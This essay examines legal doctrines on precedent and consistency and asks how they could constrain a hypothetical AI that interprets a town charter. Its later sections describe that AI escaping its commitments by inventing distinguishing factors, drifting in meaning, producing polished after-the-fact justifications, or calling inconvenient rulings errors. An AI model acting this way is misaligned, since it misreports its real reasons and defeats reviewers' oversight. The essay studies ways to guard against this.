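An interpreter can give reasons and still keep its freedom in later cases by limiting how far those reasons apply. In *Bush v. Gore* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the recount of presidential votes in Florida. It reasoned that officials in different places were judging similar ballots by different standards, which denied voters equal protection. That reasoning could apply to many American elections, because counties use different machines and procedures, but the Court added that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances".

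Such a sentence still leaves the court with some commitment. The most natural way to model it treats every fact in the winner's favour as part of the reason, which gives the ruling the scope it has on the result model. A later recount with even less uniform standards, and no better argument for continuing it, should still be decided the same way. To avoid being bound even in that case, a court would have to deny that its ruling was a precedent at all. Courts may also disregard the limit, as a federal appeals court did in 2011 when it relied on *Bush v. Gore* in a dispute over provisional ballots in Ohio.

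Vagueness is less conspicuous. *Setting Precedents Without Making Norms?* (Stevens, 2020) discusses *Dillon v. Legg*, a 1968 California case. A driver had killed a child in front of her mother and sister, and both claimed for emotional distress. Under the existing rule, only people the car had also endangered could recover, which covered the sister but not the mother. The court called that rule arbitrary and recognised the mother's claim. It refused to provide a replacement rule and instead told later courts to ask whether the driver could reasonably foresee the distress, considering how near the claimant was, whether she saw the accident herself, and how closely she was related to the victim.

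Judge Burke dissented and asked how near and how closely related a claimant had to be. He complained that trial courts would have to draw the lines that his own court had avoided. Stevens separates the question of whether a precedent applies to a new case from the question of whether there is a good reason to distinguish it, which a vague opinion tends to blur. A lawyer who knows that a precedent applies can start looking for a way to distinguish it, but after *Dillon* she might not know whether she needed one.

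On the result model, the mother's victory still committed the court to ruling for any other mother who stood as near, saw as much and had nothing more against her claim, whatever "foreseeable" means. But the opinion gave little guidance on the claim of an aunt who arrived a minute later. Vague reasons therefore seem to leave a ruling with roughly the force of its result alone, and the vagueness matters most in the cases people are likely to dispute.

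Giving several reasons can have a similar effect. Suppose the interpreter upholds the flood order because the danger was grave and imminent and because the town supplied food and beds. If each reason was sufficient on its own, the interpreter has ranked both {G, I} and {F} above {L}, and so has committed itself to more than if it had given only one. It would then have to allow people in no danger to be confined for a long time, as long as somebody feeds them and they have no other objection. If the reasons were sufficient only together, it has ranked {G, I, F} above {L}, which is a much smaller commitment. An opinion that leaves this unclear lets the interpreter decide later. It can free people who had no food by saying that it relied on the combination, or uphold their confinement by saying that the danger was always enough.

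The most flexible method is to find a new distinguishing factor each time. Suppose the interpreter frees one family because they had no hearing. The next family also had no hearing, but the interpreter upholds their confinement because the administrator issued the order at night. It upholds a third family's confinement because their house stood near the river. Each ruling passes the consistency test because the case has a new factor favoring confinement, so the first ruling never helps anyone else.

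The test cannot detect this because it takes the list of factors as given. Someone has to judge from the charter's text and purpose whether the hour of the order is legally relevant. The tactic still constrains the interpreter, because each difference is itself a reason that applies to later cases. The interpreter can reduce that constraint by naming every fact in the administrator's favour as part of the reason, as a court does when it limits a ruling to its facts. A reader learns very little from seeing this once, but if it happens in case after case, she should suspect that the stated factors are not deciding anything.

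### The defence of narrow reasons

A narrow reason may also be the honest choice for a court that does not yet know what the general rule should be. In *One Case at a Time* (1999), the law professor Cass Sunstein argued that a court that decides only the dispute before it makes fewer mistakes about situations it has not considered, and that its mistakes do less damage. Such a court also leaves elected bodies free to settle the larger question. Sunstein accepted that courts should sometimes rule more broadly, because people may need a clear rule to plan around and a court that declines to supply one leaves the work to later courts.

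His argument about democracy suits a charter fairly well. The townspeople, not the interpreter, can amend the text, so a broad interpretation can settle a question they might have preferred to decide themselves. A narrow flood ruling would have left them to consider infections when one occurred.

Stevens agrees that judges must decide for reasons and publish them, and that the common law should aim at clear general norms. But a judge may be confident that a decision is right, and able to justify it, without being confident that she can formulate a good norm for later cases. Stevens argues that the rule of law may itself then favour an opinion that gives the reasons and leaves the norm for later. She is answering theorists such as Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that the rule of law always requires courts to formulate a general norm.

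The later history of *Dillon* gives both sides some support. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), the California Supreme Court turned the loose guidelines into firm requirements, including that the claimant be present at the accident and aware at the time that the victim is being injured. By then the court had seen many more claims, so it probably wrote a better-informed rule than it could have in 1968. But for twenty-one years claimants had found it hard to predict how the standard would apply, which is roughly what Burke had feared.

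Frederick Schauer later gave another reason for caution in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* (2006), where he questioned the common belief that judges make better law because they have a real dispute in front of them. People tend to overestimate how common something is when it comes easily to mind, so a judge who has just heard a dramatic case can mistake it for a typical one. She may then write a rule for thousands of cases that don't resemble it. This makes his argument about commitment more troubling, because a court that generalises from an unusual case has committed itself to the generalisation. The flood ruling's remark about what a confinement prevents may be an example, because it sounds obvious during a flood but much less so when the administrator relies on a forecast.

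Emily Sherwin replied to Schauer in *Judges as Rulemakers* (2006). She accepted much of his diagnosis but thought that some traditional habits of common law judges work against the bias. A judge who looks through earlier decisions for analogies must think about disputes other than the vivid one in court, and a judge who must follow precedent cannot simply write the rule that the current facts suggest. If Sherwin is right, a court with a large and varied record can more safely speak in general terms than a court with a short one. These habits help less at the start, and when the town's interpreter wrote the flood ruling, it had no other confinement case to compare with it.

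These arguments justify narrow reasons when a court has seen few cases. They are less persuasive when an interpreter has decided fifty confinement cases and still says that each one depends on its own facts. By then it has the experience that Stevens and Sunstein wanted courts to wait for. There may be no principle to find if it still cannot state one.

### Records that already contain a conflict

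Horty's basic models assume that the existing case base is consistent, but real case bases often are not, because courts overlook cases or disagree with one another. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2025) gives an example of two trade secret cases. In both, the plaintiff had taken security measures and the product could be reverse-engineered. The plaintiff in Case 1 won despite having disclosed the secret to outsiders. The plaintiff in Case 2 lost, even though that plaintiff had disclosed nothing and the defendant had used deception. These decisions are inconsistent because the losing plaintiff's position was better in every respect in which the cases differed.

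Case 3 then has all four factors. It is at least as strong for the plaintiff as Case 1, so the plaintiff must win. But because the plaintiff has now disclosed the secret, it is also at least as strong for the defendant as Case 2, so the defendant must win. Either side can cite a precedent that appears to settle the matter, so an inconsistent record gives a court more freedom. Since conflicts tend to accumulate, a long record may constrain an interpreter less than a short one.

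Common law systems deal with such conflicts by looking beyond the facts. A court may disregard decisions by courts that have no authority over it. Among the rest, the more recent decision of the higher court prevails. *When Precedents Clash* (Di Florio, Dong and Rotolo, 2024) also models two ways a precedent can lose its force. A court with the power to overrule it may do so, or a court may have decided it *per incuriam* (in ignorance of a precedent that should have controlled it).

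A single AI interpreter would have no higher court above it unless the charter provided one. If its latest ruling always prevailed, it could escape any commitment by breaking it, since the contradictory ruling would become the law. In the 2024 paper's model, a court that is bound by its own decisions may overrule them only in cases that meet some special condition. The paper mentions the UK Supreme Court's practice of sitting in a larger panel than usual when it departs from an earlier decision. A charter could similarly require the interpreter to announce that it was overruling itself, name the earlier ruling and explain why. A contradictory ruling without such an announcement would then count as an error and would not change the law.

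The interpreter would also need a way to continue after two of its rulings accidentally conflict, because a test that demands complete consistency fails every new ruling once the record contains one contradiction. One remedy is to require only that a new ruling not add another conflict. This keeps the rest of the record in force, although it doesn't explain why the two original litigants were treated differently.

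### Who decides which factors are present

Everything so far assumes that someone has already turned each case into a list of factors, a step that can decide the outcome. Suppose a clerk accepts the interpreter's reading of "imminent" in the infection ruling and records that case with I among its factors. Unless the clerk also records a new factor on the residents' side, the flood ruling then controls the case, and under the consistency test the interpreter had to uphold the confinement. If the clerk leaves I out, the interpreter was free to decide either way. The disagreement about "imminent" is now about how to label the facts instead of how to rank the reasons, and the test cannot check the labelling.

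Researchers have had to make such choices for decades. CATO, a 1990s teaching system for American trade secret law, lists twenty-six factors, thirteen for each side. Bench-Capon (2021), in *Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions*, notes that the absence of a factor does not usually help the other side. Security measures are an exception, because CATO has one factor for a plaintiff who took them and another for a plaintiff who took none. A plaintiff who took some inadequate measures may have neither factor. Someone therefore has to decide how much a plaintiff must do to count as having taken measures, and that judgment is recorded as if it were a plain fact.

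Bench-Capon's reading of *Mason v. Jack Daniel Distillery* (1987) shows how much depends on the analyst. Mason had kept the recipe for a drink called Lynchburg Lemonade fairly secret and was the only one making it, but others could easily have copied it. An Alabama court ruled for him. Bench-Capon notes that the court did not mention the product's uniqueness when it discussed copying, and he concludes that the court ranked secrecy measures alone above ease of copying. On the result model, by contrast, a later defendant could distinguish *Mason* whenever the plaintiff's product was not unique.

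This seems a reasonable reading, but the court had also said that the evidence about copying should be weighed together with the evidence for a trade secret. A more cautious reader might take that to include uniqueness. Inferring the scope of a reason from what a judge left out is risky, because judges leave things out for many different reasons. Bench-Capon warns that his analysis into factors is for illustration and that nobody should rely on it in court.

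Bench-Capon also divides each case into separate issues, such as whether the information was valuable and whether the defendant used improper means. A court can then rely on *Mason* about the value of easily copied information even if the rest of the new case is quite different. Each reason applies to more cases this way, because a difference on one issue no longer distinguishes the whole case. The analyst must also decide which issues each consideration belongs under. Bench-Capon places security measures under two issues because otherwise his model would not fit the court's decision.

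Language models could do some of this work, and recent tests measure some of the skills separately. In *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of invented trade secret cases with the factors already listed. Each task used 253 pairs, and a rule-based program supplied the correct answers. All six models made no errors in identifying the differences that could count against following the earlier case.

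The models did less well at judging which differences mattered. A difference counted as significant if one side could emphasise it and the other could not downplay it. For example, if the earlier defendant deceived the plaintiff and the new one bribed an employee, the difference is not significant, because the plaintiff can reply that bribery and deception are both improper means. When asked about one difference at a time, the five models that reason at length before answering were right 65 to 92 per cent of the time. When asked to list every significant difference in a pair of cases, they got the list exactly right only 11 to 34 per cent of the time. The sixth model, which answers without such reasoning, never got the list exactly right.

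The scoring on the last task was strict: one missing or extra factor made the whole list wrong. The models also date from mid-2025, so newer systems may well do better. But the pattern matters for an interpreter that has to follow its reasons or explain the difference, because a model that can always find a difference and often misjudges its importance could distinguish almost any precedent with an explanation that looks competent. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could find the factors in an ordinary description of a dispute, because the researchers had supplied them.

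Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, come closer to that problem. They gave three small open models short passages, each written to express one of CATO's factors, and recorded the models' internal activity. A simple classifier trained on this activity detected all twenty-six factors almost perfectly in all three models. A classifier that used a single internal feature, chosen separately for each factor, was often nearly as good. If the method worked on a real interpreter, an outsider could check whether the system had internally represented a factor that its published reason left out.

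That is still some way off. Another language model wrote the passages, which were only two to four sentences long. A classifier that used only the words and word pairs in the passages did almost as well, so the internal signals may partly reflect familiar wording. Zhang and Ashley have not yet tried the method on real judicial opinions, where several factors occur together and the parties dispute the facts. They also did not test whether the models use these signals when making decisions.

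CATO has one factor for information that someone could obtain by reverse engineering and another for information that the defendant actually obtained that way. In the smallest model, the same internal feature was the best single predictor of both. Under the charter, the town's residents depend on a similar distinction between a danger that is imminent and one that could become imminent. An automated labeller that confused the two would add I to the record of the infection case, and every later consistency test would treat it as a fact.

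## Legal doctrines that hold decision-makers to their earlier reasons

A consistency test can show that a new ruling contradicts the record, but it has no effect on the interpreter. In law, a person who notices such a contradiction can sometimes get a remedy from a court. Her complaint may be one of three distinct kinds, which people often confuse because each involves someone going back on something.

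Suppose the town's administrator persuades the interpreter in one case that "imminent" means within a few days, then argues in the next case that a danger ten months away is imminent. Estoppel, a legal bar on contradicting one's earlier position, may prevent her from making the second argument.

Now suppose the administrator's office promises a resident that she may leave during any flood to look after her father, and she relies on the promise and moves him to a cottage outside the town. If the administrator then confines her, she can complain that she relied on the promise, and courts deal with this complaint by protecting expectations. Another resident received no promise and relied on nothing, but the administrator confined him after letting his neighbour leave in the same circumstances. He needs consistency review, in which a court compares a decision with the decision-maker's earlier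 decisions and reasons, and expects an explanation if like cases were decided differently.

### Estoppel and the middle of the river

In 1740, King George II set the boundary between New Hampshire and Maine at the "Middle of the River" Piscataqua. In a 1970s US Supreme Court case over lobster fishing, the two states agreed that the phrase meant the middle of the main navigation channel. The Court accepted their reading and wrote it into its judgment. In 2000, New Hampshire sued again. Relying on historical records, it now claimed that the boundary ran along the Maine shore, which would have given it the whole river and a naval shipyard. The Court dismissed the claim in *New Hampshire v. Maine* (2001).

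The Court applied judicial estoppel, which bars a party that wins with one position in a legal proceeding from later taking the opposite position merely because its interests have changed. Judges usually consider whether the positions clearly conflict, whether a court accepted the first one, and whether the switch would give the party an unfair advantage. An argument that failed matters much less because no court has acted on it. Judges apply the doctrine at their discretion, and the Court said the answer might differ if, for example, essential facts or public policy had changed, or a government's interest in enforcing the law was at stake.

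Judicial estoppel protects a court from litigants who change their positions to suit the moment, but it does not limit what the court itself may decide later. In the town, it might stop the administrator from giving "imminent" two meanings in two cases, although she would probably reply that public policy had changed. It would not stop the interpreter from doing the same. The doctrines that bind decision-makers also deal with contradiction, but they rest on other grounds and allow much more change.

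A special master, whom the Court had appointed in the 1970s to examine the evidence, concluded that the king's words referred to the geographic middle of the river. The Court preferred the states' definition because it was reasonable and not "wholly contrary to relevant evidence". New Hampshire later came back with its records, but in 2001 the Court held the state to what it had agreed, without deciding what the king had meant. That seems fair between two governments that had settled a dispute. It would be a poor way to interpret a charter, because the residents whom the word "imminent" protects are mostly not parties to any particular case, and the parties should not be able to set its meaning by agreement.

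### Judging an agency by the reasons it gave

American administrative law has a stricter rule about reasons, and it does apply to the decision-maker. Federal agencies decide many disputes under powers from Congress, and courts review their decisions. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the managers of a utility company had bought its preferred shares while the Securities and Exchange Commission was considering how to reorganise the company. The Commission refused to let them exchange those shares on the same terms as other shareholders because, it said, earlier court decisions barred people in a position of trust from profiting in this way.

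The Supreme Court thought the earlier decisions did not go so far. The Commission might have had other good grounds for its order, but the Court refused to uphold the order on grounds the Commission had not given. A court must judge an agency's decision by the agency's own stated reasons. If those reasons fail, the court normally sends the case back to the agency (a remand).

The Commission reconsidered the case and reached the same result against the managers, but with a better explanation. This time it relied on the purposes of the statute and its own experience of reorganisations, and the Court upheld the order in 1947.

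The *Chenery* rule therefore holds an agency to its stated reason only in the case where it gave that reason. But without some rule of this kind, comparing reasons across cases would be pointless, because an agency could replace an awkward reason as soon as anyone quoted it.

### How American agencies may change position

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court has used these words to develop a doctrine about agencies that change position, which it set out as two questions in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing the policy and gave good reasons for the new one. The agency must also take account of any serious reliance on the old policy.

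The standard is fairly low, as *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) shows. For years, the Federal Communications Commission had treated a single swear word in a live broadcast as too brief to be indecent. It then changed its policy and ruled against Fox over two awards shows. The Court upheld the change. An agency need not show that its new reasons are better than its old ones, and it normally need not explain a new policy more fully than it would a first policy on the same subject. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, had said that a general rule constrained him in the next case, but he demanded much less of an agency, which has authority to make policy.

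In 2012, the Court still set aside the Commission's rulings against the broadcasters, because they had no fair notice when the programmes aired that a single word could be indecent. An agency that explains a change of policy well can apply the new policy in future, but it may not be able to punish people for what they did under the old one.

*Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016) shows how an agency can fail the test. For decades, the Department of Labor had treated service advisers at car dealerships as exempt from overtime pay, and dealerships had built their pay arrangements around the exemption. In 2011, the department reversed its position with almost no explanation. Because of that, the Court gave the new regulation no weight and told the lower court to interpret the statute without it. The case returned two years later, and the Court held that the statute's wording exempted the advisers.

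In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents* (2020), the department had ended a programme that let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children stay and work there. The Attorney General had advised that the programme was unlawful. The Court held that the department had acted arbitrarily because it had not considered keeping the protection from deportation without the other benefits, or how people had arranged their lives around the programme. A later Secretary had written a memorandum with fuller reasons, but the Court applied the *Chenery* rule and refused to consider the new ones because they came after the decision. The department could still end the programme if it did so properly.

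The 2025 case concerned what counts as a change. Makers of flavoured e-cigarettes needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep selling them. The FDA issued guidance on what evidence to submit and then, by its own estimate, refused 320 applicants who wanted to sell about 1.2 million products. Two of the companies argued that the FDA had changed its requirements after they applied. It had told manufacturers that no specific studies were necessary, then rejected the two companies' applications because they lacked a randomised controlled trial, a study following the same people over time, or equally rigorous evidence.

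The Court found the FDA's refusals consistent enough with the guidance on scientific evidence, on which flavours to compare, and on types of device. Justice Alito found it hard to locate "in all this verbiage any specific commitments". The FDA had discussed the strengths of many kinds of evidence without setting a clear test, so its later decisions had little to contradict. This should worry anyone who hopes to hold an agency to its words, because, as with the vague standard in *Dillon v. Legg*, lengthy reasons may contain few commitments.

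The companies also had an internal FDA memorandum that appeared to state the real policy. It called the absence of the two named kinds of study a "fatal flaw" that would probably lead to refusal. But the FDA had replaced it with a more flexible memorandum, and told the Court that it had not relied on the first. The Court presumed that officials had behaved properly and accepted this. It was also unsympathetic to companies that had counted on lenient enforcement. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes* (2025) quotes the Court's statement that a belief about how an agency will use its enforcement discretion is not a "serious reliance interest".

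The FDA had made one fairly definite statement, that applicants' marketing plans would be "critical". It then decided not to evaluate the plans "for the sake of efficiency". At the Supreme Court, the FDA no longer contested that this was an error, but argued that it was harmless because the agency had read very similar plans from other companies and refused those companies too. The Court sent this question back to the lower court and said that returning a case to the agency is sometimes unnecessary, for example when only one of the agency's many findings is unsound. An agency's decision can therefore stand even if the agency broke a specific commitment, provided that honoring it would have made no difference.

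### The burden of explanation in Canada

Canadian law states the duty to explain a departure more directly. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies living there under false names. The official in charge of citizenship had decided that he was not a Canadian citizen, because the law excludes children of certain representatives of foreign governments. The Court found this interpretation unreasonable and used the case to restate how courts should review administrative decisions generally.

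Administrative decision-makers in Canada do not have to follow their own earlier decisions in the way courts follow precedent. The Supreme Court of Canada has accepted that their independence will lead to some disagreement among them. But people may expect officials to generally treat like cases alike, and may expect that the result will not depend merely on who decides. If a decision-maker departs from a longstanding practice or an established line of its own decisions, it must therefore explain the departure in its reasons, or the decision is unreasonable.

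The usual remedy is to send the case back to the decision-maker, who may then reach the same result with better reasons. A court can decline to send the case back when only one outcome is possible. The Court declined in *Vavilov* because, on the proper reading of the statute, Mr. Vavilov was a citizen and the official had nothing left to decide.

Lawyers assisting the Court had asked that judges settle a statute's meaning themselves when members of one tribunal keep disagreeing about it. The Court agreed that it is contrary to the rule of law for a law's meaning to depend on who decides the case, but it could not identify the point at which ordinary disagreement becomes that serious. It preferred to let tribunals resolve such conflicts through their own procedures, with courts pointing out the problem when they notice it. If the conflict continues, a tribunal may find it harder to justify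 decisions that merely prolong it.

Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* describes a later case, *Pepa*, in which the Supreme Court of Canada found a decision unreasonable partly because the decision-maker had not explained why the precedents it followed applied to the case. It had also failed to justify its interpretation by the statute's text, context and purpose. So a Canadian decision-maker may have to explain why it is following an earlier decision as well as why it is departing from one. This matters for drift because most of the other doctrines apply only when a decision-maker has changed course, and an interpreter that drifts will usually claim that it hasn't.

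### Promises and equal treatment in England

English courts protect "legitimate expectations". The best-known example is *R v North and East Devon Health Authority, ex parte Coughlan* (1999). A health authority had persuaded a severely disabled woman to move to a new home by promising that she could live there for life, and later decided to close it. The Court of Appeal held the authority to its promise because no public interest was strong enough to justify breaking it. The promise was clear and made to a small group of people, and she had given up her previous home because of it.

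This protection depends on what the authority told the person. Someone who received no promise has to argue from equal treatment, and in *R (Gallaher Group Ltd) v Competition and Markets Authority* (2018) the UK Supreme Court declined to make that a separate ground for challenging a decision. The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, had been investigating the tobacco trade, and several companies admitted breaking the law in return for lower penalties. One of them, TM Retail, asked what would happen if it did not appeal and others did. The Office assured TM Retail that it would benefit from any successful appeal. Gallaher and another company, Somerfield, had similar settlements but no such assurance.

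Six companies appealed and won. The Office repaid TM Retail's penalty because of the assurance, but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield. The Court of Appeal thought this was unequal treatment. It ordered that the two companies be paid the amount of their penalties with interest, according to Monckton Chambers' *Gallaher v CMA Case Note* (2018). The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision.

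Lord Carnwath, who gave the main judgment, called consistency generally desirable but not an absolute rule. Goudie (2018), in *Administrative Law Principles*, summarises the result as treating consistency generally as an aspect of rationality. Carter, in *Public and regulatory*, explains that an authority should treat cases uniformly unless it has a valid reason not to. The authority itself decides whether it has such a reason, and a court will intervene only if that decision is irrational.

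The Office had a valid reason. TM Retail had given up its appeal because of the assurance and would have had a strong case for appealing late if the Office had broken its word. The other two companies had knowingly taken the risk that someone else's appeal would succeed. They had a legitimate expectation of equal treatment, since the Office had expressly committed to it, but the Court held that this alone did not entitle them to any money.

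### Settled practice in Germany

German law gives equal treatment more force, and it binds an authority to its practice rather than its statements. Article 3 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, makes everyone equal before the law. If an authority regularly uses its discretion in a certain way, others in the same position can demand the same treatment. Lawyers call this *Selbstbindung der Verwaltung*, the self-binding of the administration.

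In *Gerichtsbescheid v. 27.05.2021* (2021), the Munich administrative court (VG München) considered a discretionary grant of Bavarian public money to which no statute entitled the applicant. The court explained that applicants have a right to such a grant only in exceptional cases, in particular when the equality clause binds the authority to its own settled practice.

An authority's written instructions to its staff do not create a right by themselves. A police officer training for a higher grade relied on a ministry directive to claim a flat-rate payment for cleaning his clothes. The police give this payment to officers who deal with decomposing bodies and burnt-out buildings. The administrative court in Würzburg (VG Würzburg) rejected his claim in *Urteil v. 19.05.2026* (2026), because the directive mattered only as far as the police across Bavaria followed it in practice, and they did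 not pay officers in training.

The German doctrine is almost the reverse of Schauer's argument about stated reasons. It commits an authority to a consistent practice even if nobody has ever stated a reason for it, but not to a general statement that nobody acts on. The authority may change its practice for the future if it has an objective reason and applies the change to everyone alike. It may also treat an unusual case differently.

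The main doctrines differ in whom they bind and how easily that person can escape.

| Doctrine | Whom it binds | To what | What permits departure | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judicial estoppel (US) | A litigant | A position on which it won an earlier case | New facts or a change in public policy, at the court's discretion | The court rejects the contrary position |
| *Chenery* rule (US) | An agency | The reasons it gave for the decision under review | Usually nothing, though some errors are harmless | Remand |
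| Change of position (US) | An agency | Its existing policy | Awareness of the change, good reasons, attention to reliance | The court sets the decision aside, usually with a remand |
| Reasonableness review (Canada) | An administrative decision-maker | Longstanding practice and established decisions | An adequate explanation | Remand |
| Legitimate expectation (England) | A public authority | A clear promise or an established practice | A sufficient public interest | The court quashes the decision and may enforce the promise |
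| Consistency as rationality (England) | A public authority | Its treatment of like cases | Any rational ground for the difference | The court quashes the decision |
| Self-binding (Germany) | The administration | Its actual practice | An objective reason, or the practice being unlawful | Equal treatment or a fresh decision |

### Most of these doctrines allow change

A public authority can usually abandon its earlier reason if it admits the change and explains why. For example, the Federal Communications Commission was free to tighten its policy on swearing, and a Canadian tribunal may depart from an established line of decisions. This is roughly the duty that survived the objections to Schauer's argument, which is to follow an earlier reason or explain the difference. Courts in several countries have found this duty workable, which is some evidence that it is neither too vague to apply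 nor too strict for officials to follow.

Explaining a change of position does not always make it lawful. New Hampshire could not have saved its claim by explaining candidly that it had changed its mind, and the health authority in *Coughlan* lost even though it explained why it wanted to close the home. In both cases, someone else had relied on the earlier position, Maine by settling a boundary dispute and Ms Coughlan by moving house. The broadcasters who won in 2012 were likewise objecting to the treatment of their own past broadcasts, and could not stop the new policy from applying to later programmes. Courts forbid change mainly to protect identifiable people from its effects, and very rarely hold an authority permanently to a general view about what the law means.

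Courts can also enforce a duty to explain more easily when an agency gives no explanation than when it gives a bad one. A judge can readily see that the Department of Labor gave almost no reasons. It is harder for her to fault an agency that gives three pages of plausible reasons, particularly because she is not supposed to substitute her own judgment for the agency's. Officials who expect review may learn to write such explanations. The duty probably still does some good, because it records the date of the change and a reason for it, which gives critics something specific to challenge.

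### No right to the repetition of an unlawful practice

German lawyers have a maxim, *keine Gleichheit im Unrecht* ("no equality in illegality"). If a building authority has unlawfully let one owner build a house in a protected forest, her neighbour cannot demand permission to build another. Although the authority has treated the two owners differently, the neighbour is asking it to break the law again. The constitution binds the administration to statute, and a right to have unlawful decisions repeated would let officials change a statute by repeatedly disobeying it.

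Most German lawyers accept the maxim, although some scholars complain that courts repeat it without working out its limits. The maxim does not permit arbitrary enforcement. If a forest contains ten illegal houses, the authority may not pick out one owner it dislikes and order only hers demolished. It needs some reasonable plan for dealing with the others. The owner can object to such an order, but she still acquires no right to an illegal house.

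English judges reached a similar result in *Gallaher*, although the error there was a mistaken assurance and not a clear breach of a statute. Monckton Chambers reports that the judge who first heard the case said that, as a general rule, an authority should not repeat a mistake "where public funds are concerned". In the Supreme Court, Lord Sumption said that the Office's error was giving TM Retail the assurance, not failing to give one to everybody else. Lord Briggs added that an authority may have to choose between repeating a mistake and treating people unequally, and that the choice belongs to the authority as long as it acts lawfully and rationally. So the Office had no duty to extend its mistake to others, but it could honour the assurance for the one company that had relied on it.

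American courts are stricter where a statute controls the money. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy welder asked how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. An official gave him out-of-date information, so he took on extra work and lost six months of payments. The Supreme Court held that the mistake could not entitle him to money that Congress had not authorised, even though he had relied on the advice in good faith.

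In *Regents*, the department believed that its programme was illegal, and Justice Thomas argued in dissent that an agency needs no further reason to end an illegal programme. The majority found that the legal objection concerned only part of the programme, and that the department still had choices about the rest and about how to wind it down. It didn't hold that the department had to keep an unlawful programme. People may therefore have a claim to careful treatment while an authority corrects an earlier illegality, even though they have no claim to its continuing.

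Taken together, these cases give the text priority over consistency. The main exception is *New Hampshire v. Maine*, where the Court held a state to an agreed reading without deciding whether it was the best one. But that case bound a litigant, and the reading was at least a possible one. A person who wants an authority to repeat a past practice generally loses if the practice was clearly outside the law. She may do better if the text was ambiguous and allowed the practice. The practice is then a good reason to treat her the same way, because the authority can be consistent and still follow the text.

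### What the doctrines would require of an AI interpreter

No court has applied these doctrines to an AI system that interprets a constitution, so their consequences for one can only be inferred. They also fit imperfectly, because most were made for agencies, which may change their own policies, whereas the town's interpreter may only apply the charter. It therefore has no authority to adopt a new reading on the ground that it has found a better policy on confinement. It should have to show that the new reading fits the text better than the old one, which is more than *Fox* requires of an agency.

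A *Chenery* rule would be valuable. If a resident challenged a ruling, the interpreter would have to defend it using only the reasons it published at the time. A language model will readily write a new justification when asked, and so will the company that built it. A reviewer who accepted these later justifications could never establish what the ruling had committed the interpreter to. The rule would not show that the published reason had actually produced the ruling, but *Chenery* does not show this for human agencies either.

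The duty to acknowledge a change would also be fairly easy to impose. Before each ruling, the interpreter could search its whole record, list the earlier reasons that cover the new case, and state whether it was following or rejecting each one. Human officials can plead that they overlooked an old decision, but a system with the complete record and time to search it has little excuse. *Vavilov* suggests applying the same duty across versions and copies of the system. If several copies hear confinement cases at once and disagree about what "imminent" means, a resident's freedom depends on which copy hears her case, much as it might depend on which official was on duty.

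These duties would be of limited help against the infection ruling. The interpreter presented it as an application of the flood ruling, and a reviewer asking the first question from the e-cigarette case might well find the two "sufficiently consistent". The duty in *Pepa* is more promising because the interpreter would have had to explain why a ruling about rising water governed an infection that carriers could not pass on for ten months, and to justify the result by the words and purpose of the clause. It would have had to return to the charter for each ruling. Its explanation of the second ruling might have been arguable, but the third would have been very difficult to explain.

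The usual remedy, remand, would need to change. A remand takes a human agency months of work and causes some embarrassment, yet the Commission in *Chenery* still came back with the same order. An AI interpreter could produce a new and better-written explanation within seconds. If a reviewer can only keep asking for reasons, the interpreter will eventually supply some that pass. The reviewer would probably need the power to free the resident while the question is open, and to refuse a remand when the text permits only one answer, as the Canadian court did for Mr Vavilov.

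Putting the text above consistency is harder when the interpreter judges its own earlier rulings. Suppose the administrator asks for a fourth confinement based on a forecast, and argues that the interpreter has already allowed one. A resident replies that the earlier ruling was contrary to the charter, and that nobody has a right to have it repeated. Under the German principle, she should win if she is right about the charter. But in Germany a court independent of the building authority decides whether the first house was illegal, while in the town the decision belongs to the interpreter, which has already said that the confinement was lawful.

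The interpreter could also abuse the principle by declaring an inconvenient ruling a misreading, so that nobody could claim equal treatment under it. Requiring it to announce the error publicly would make this more awkward, but would not settle whether there had been an error. The rule that illegality creates no claim works for agencies because someone else can say what the law is. The town could use the rule against its interpreter only if the charter gave that power to another body, perhaps a panel of human judges or the residents.

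## What makes human judges keep to reasons they have published

The town's interpreter decides for itself whether its earlier rulings were right, and so do the highest courts of most countries. Nobody can order the U.S. Supreme Court to follow a reason it gave ten years ago. Its justices still cite the Court's old reasons often, and a few have followed reasons they had opposed. Why they do so is not obvious, since they could decide to stop.

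### Whether a court can bind itself

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". A man who owes his neighbour ten pounds has to pay unless the neighbour forgives the debt, but if he owes the money to himself, he can forgive it as soon as paying becomes inconvenient.

In 1898, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed that it had to follow its own earlier decisions, even ones it thought wrong. In 1966, it released itself from that rule, roughly as Hobbes described, and announced that it would depart from earlier decisions when that seemed right. Nobody had the authority to stop it, because it had made the rule itself. But the Lords then used this freedom sparingly, so a court's power to escape a commitment does not explain much about how often it will do so.

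Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin describe a related difficulty in *The Rule of Rules* (2001). Every general rule gives bad results in some cases, but its maker still has good reason to want people to follow it every time, since people who allow themselves exceptions will often misjudge them. The person applying the rule, however, has good reason to break it when it seems plainly wrong. If she follows it only when that seems best, it does not constrain her, because she would have done the same without it. A judge considering her own earlier reason is in both positions, because she made the rule and must now decide whether to follow it.

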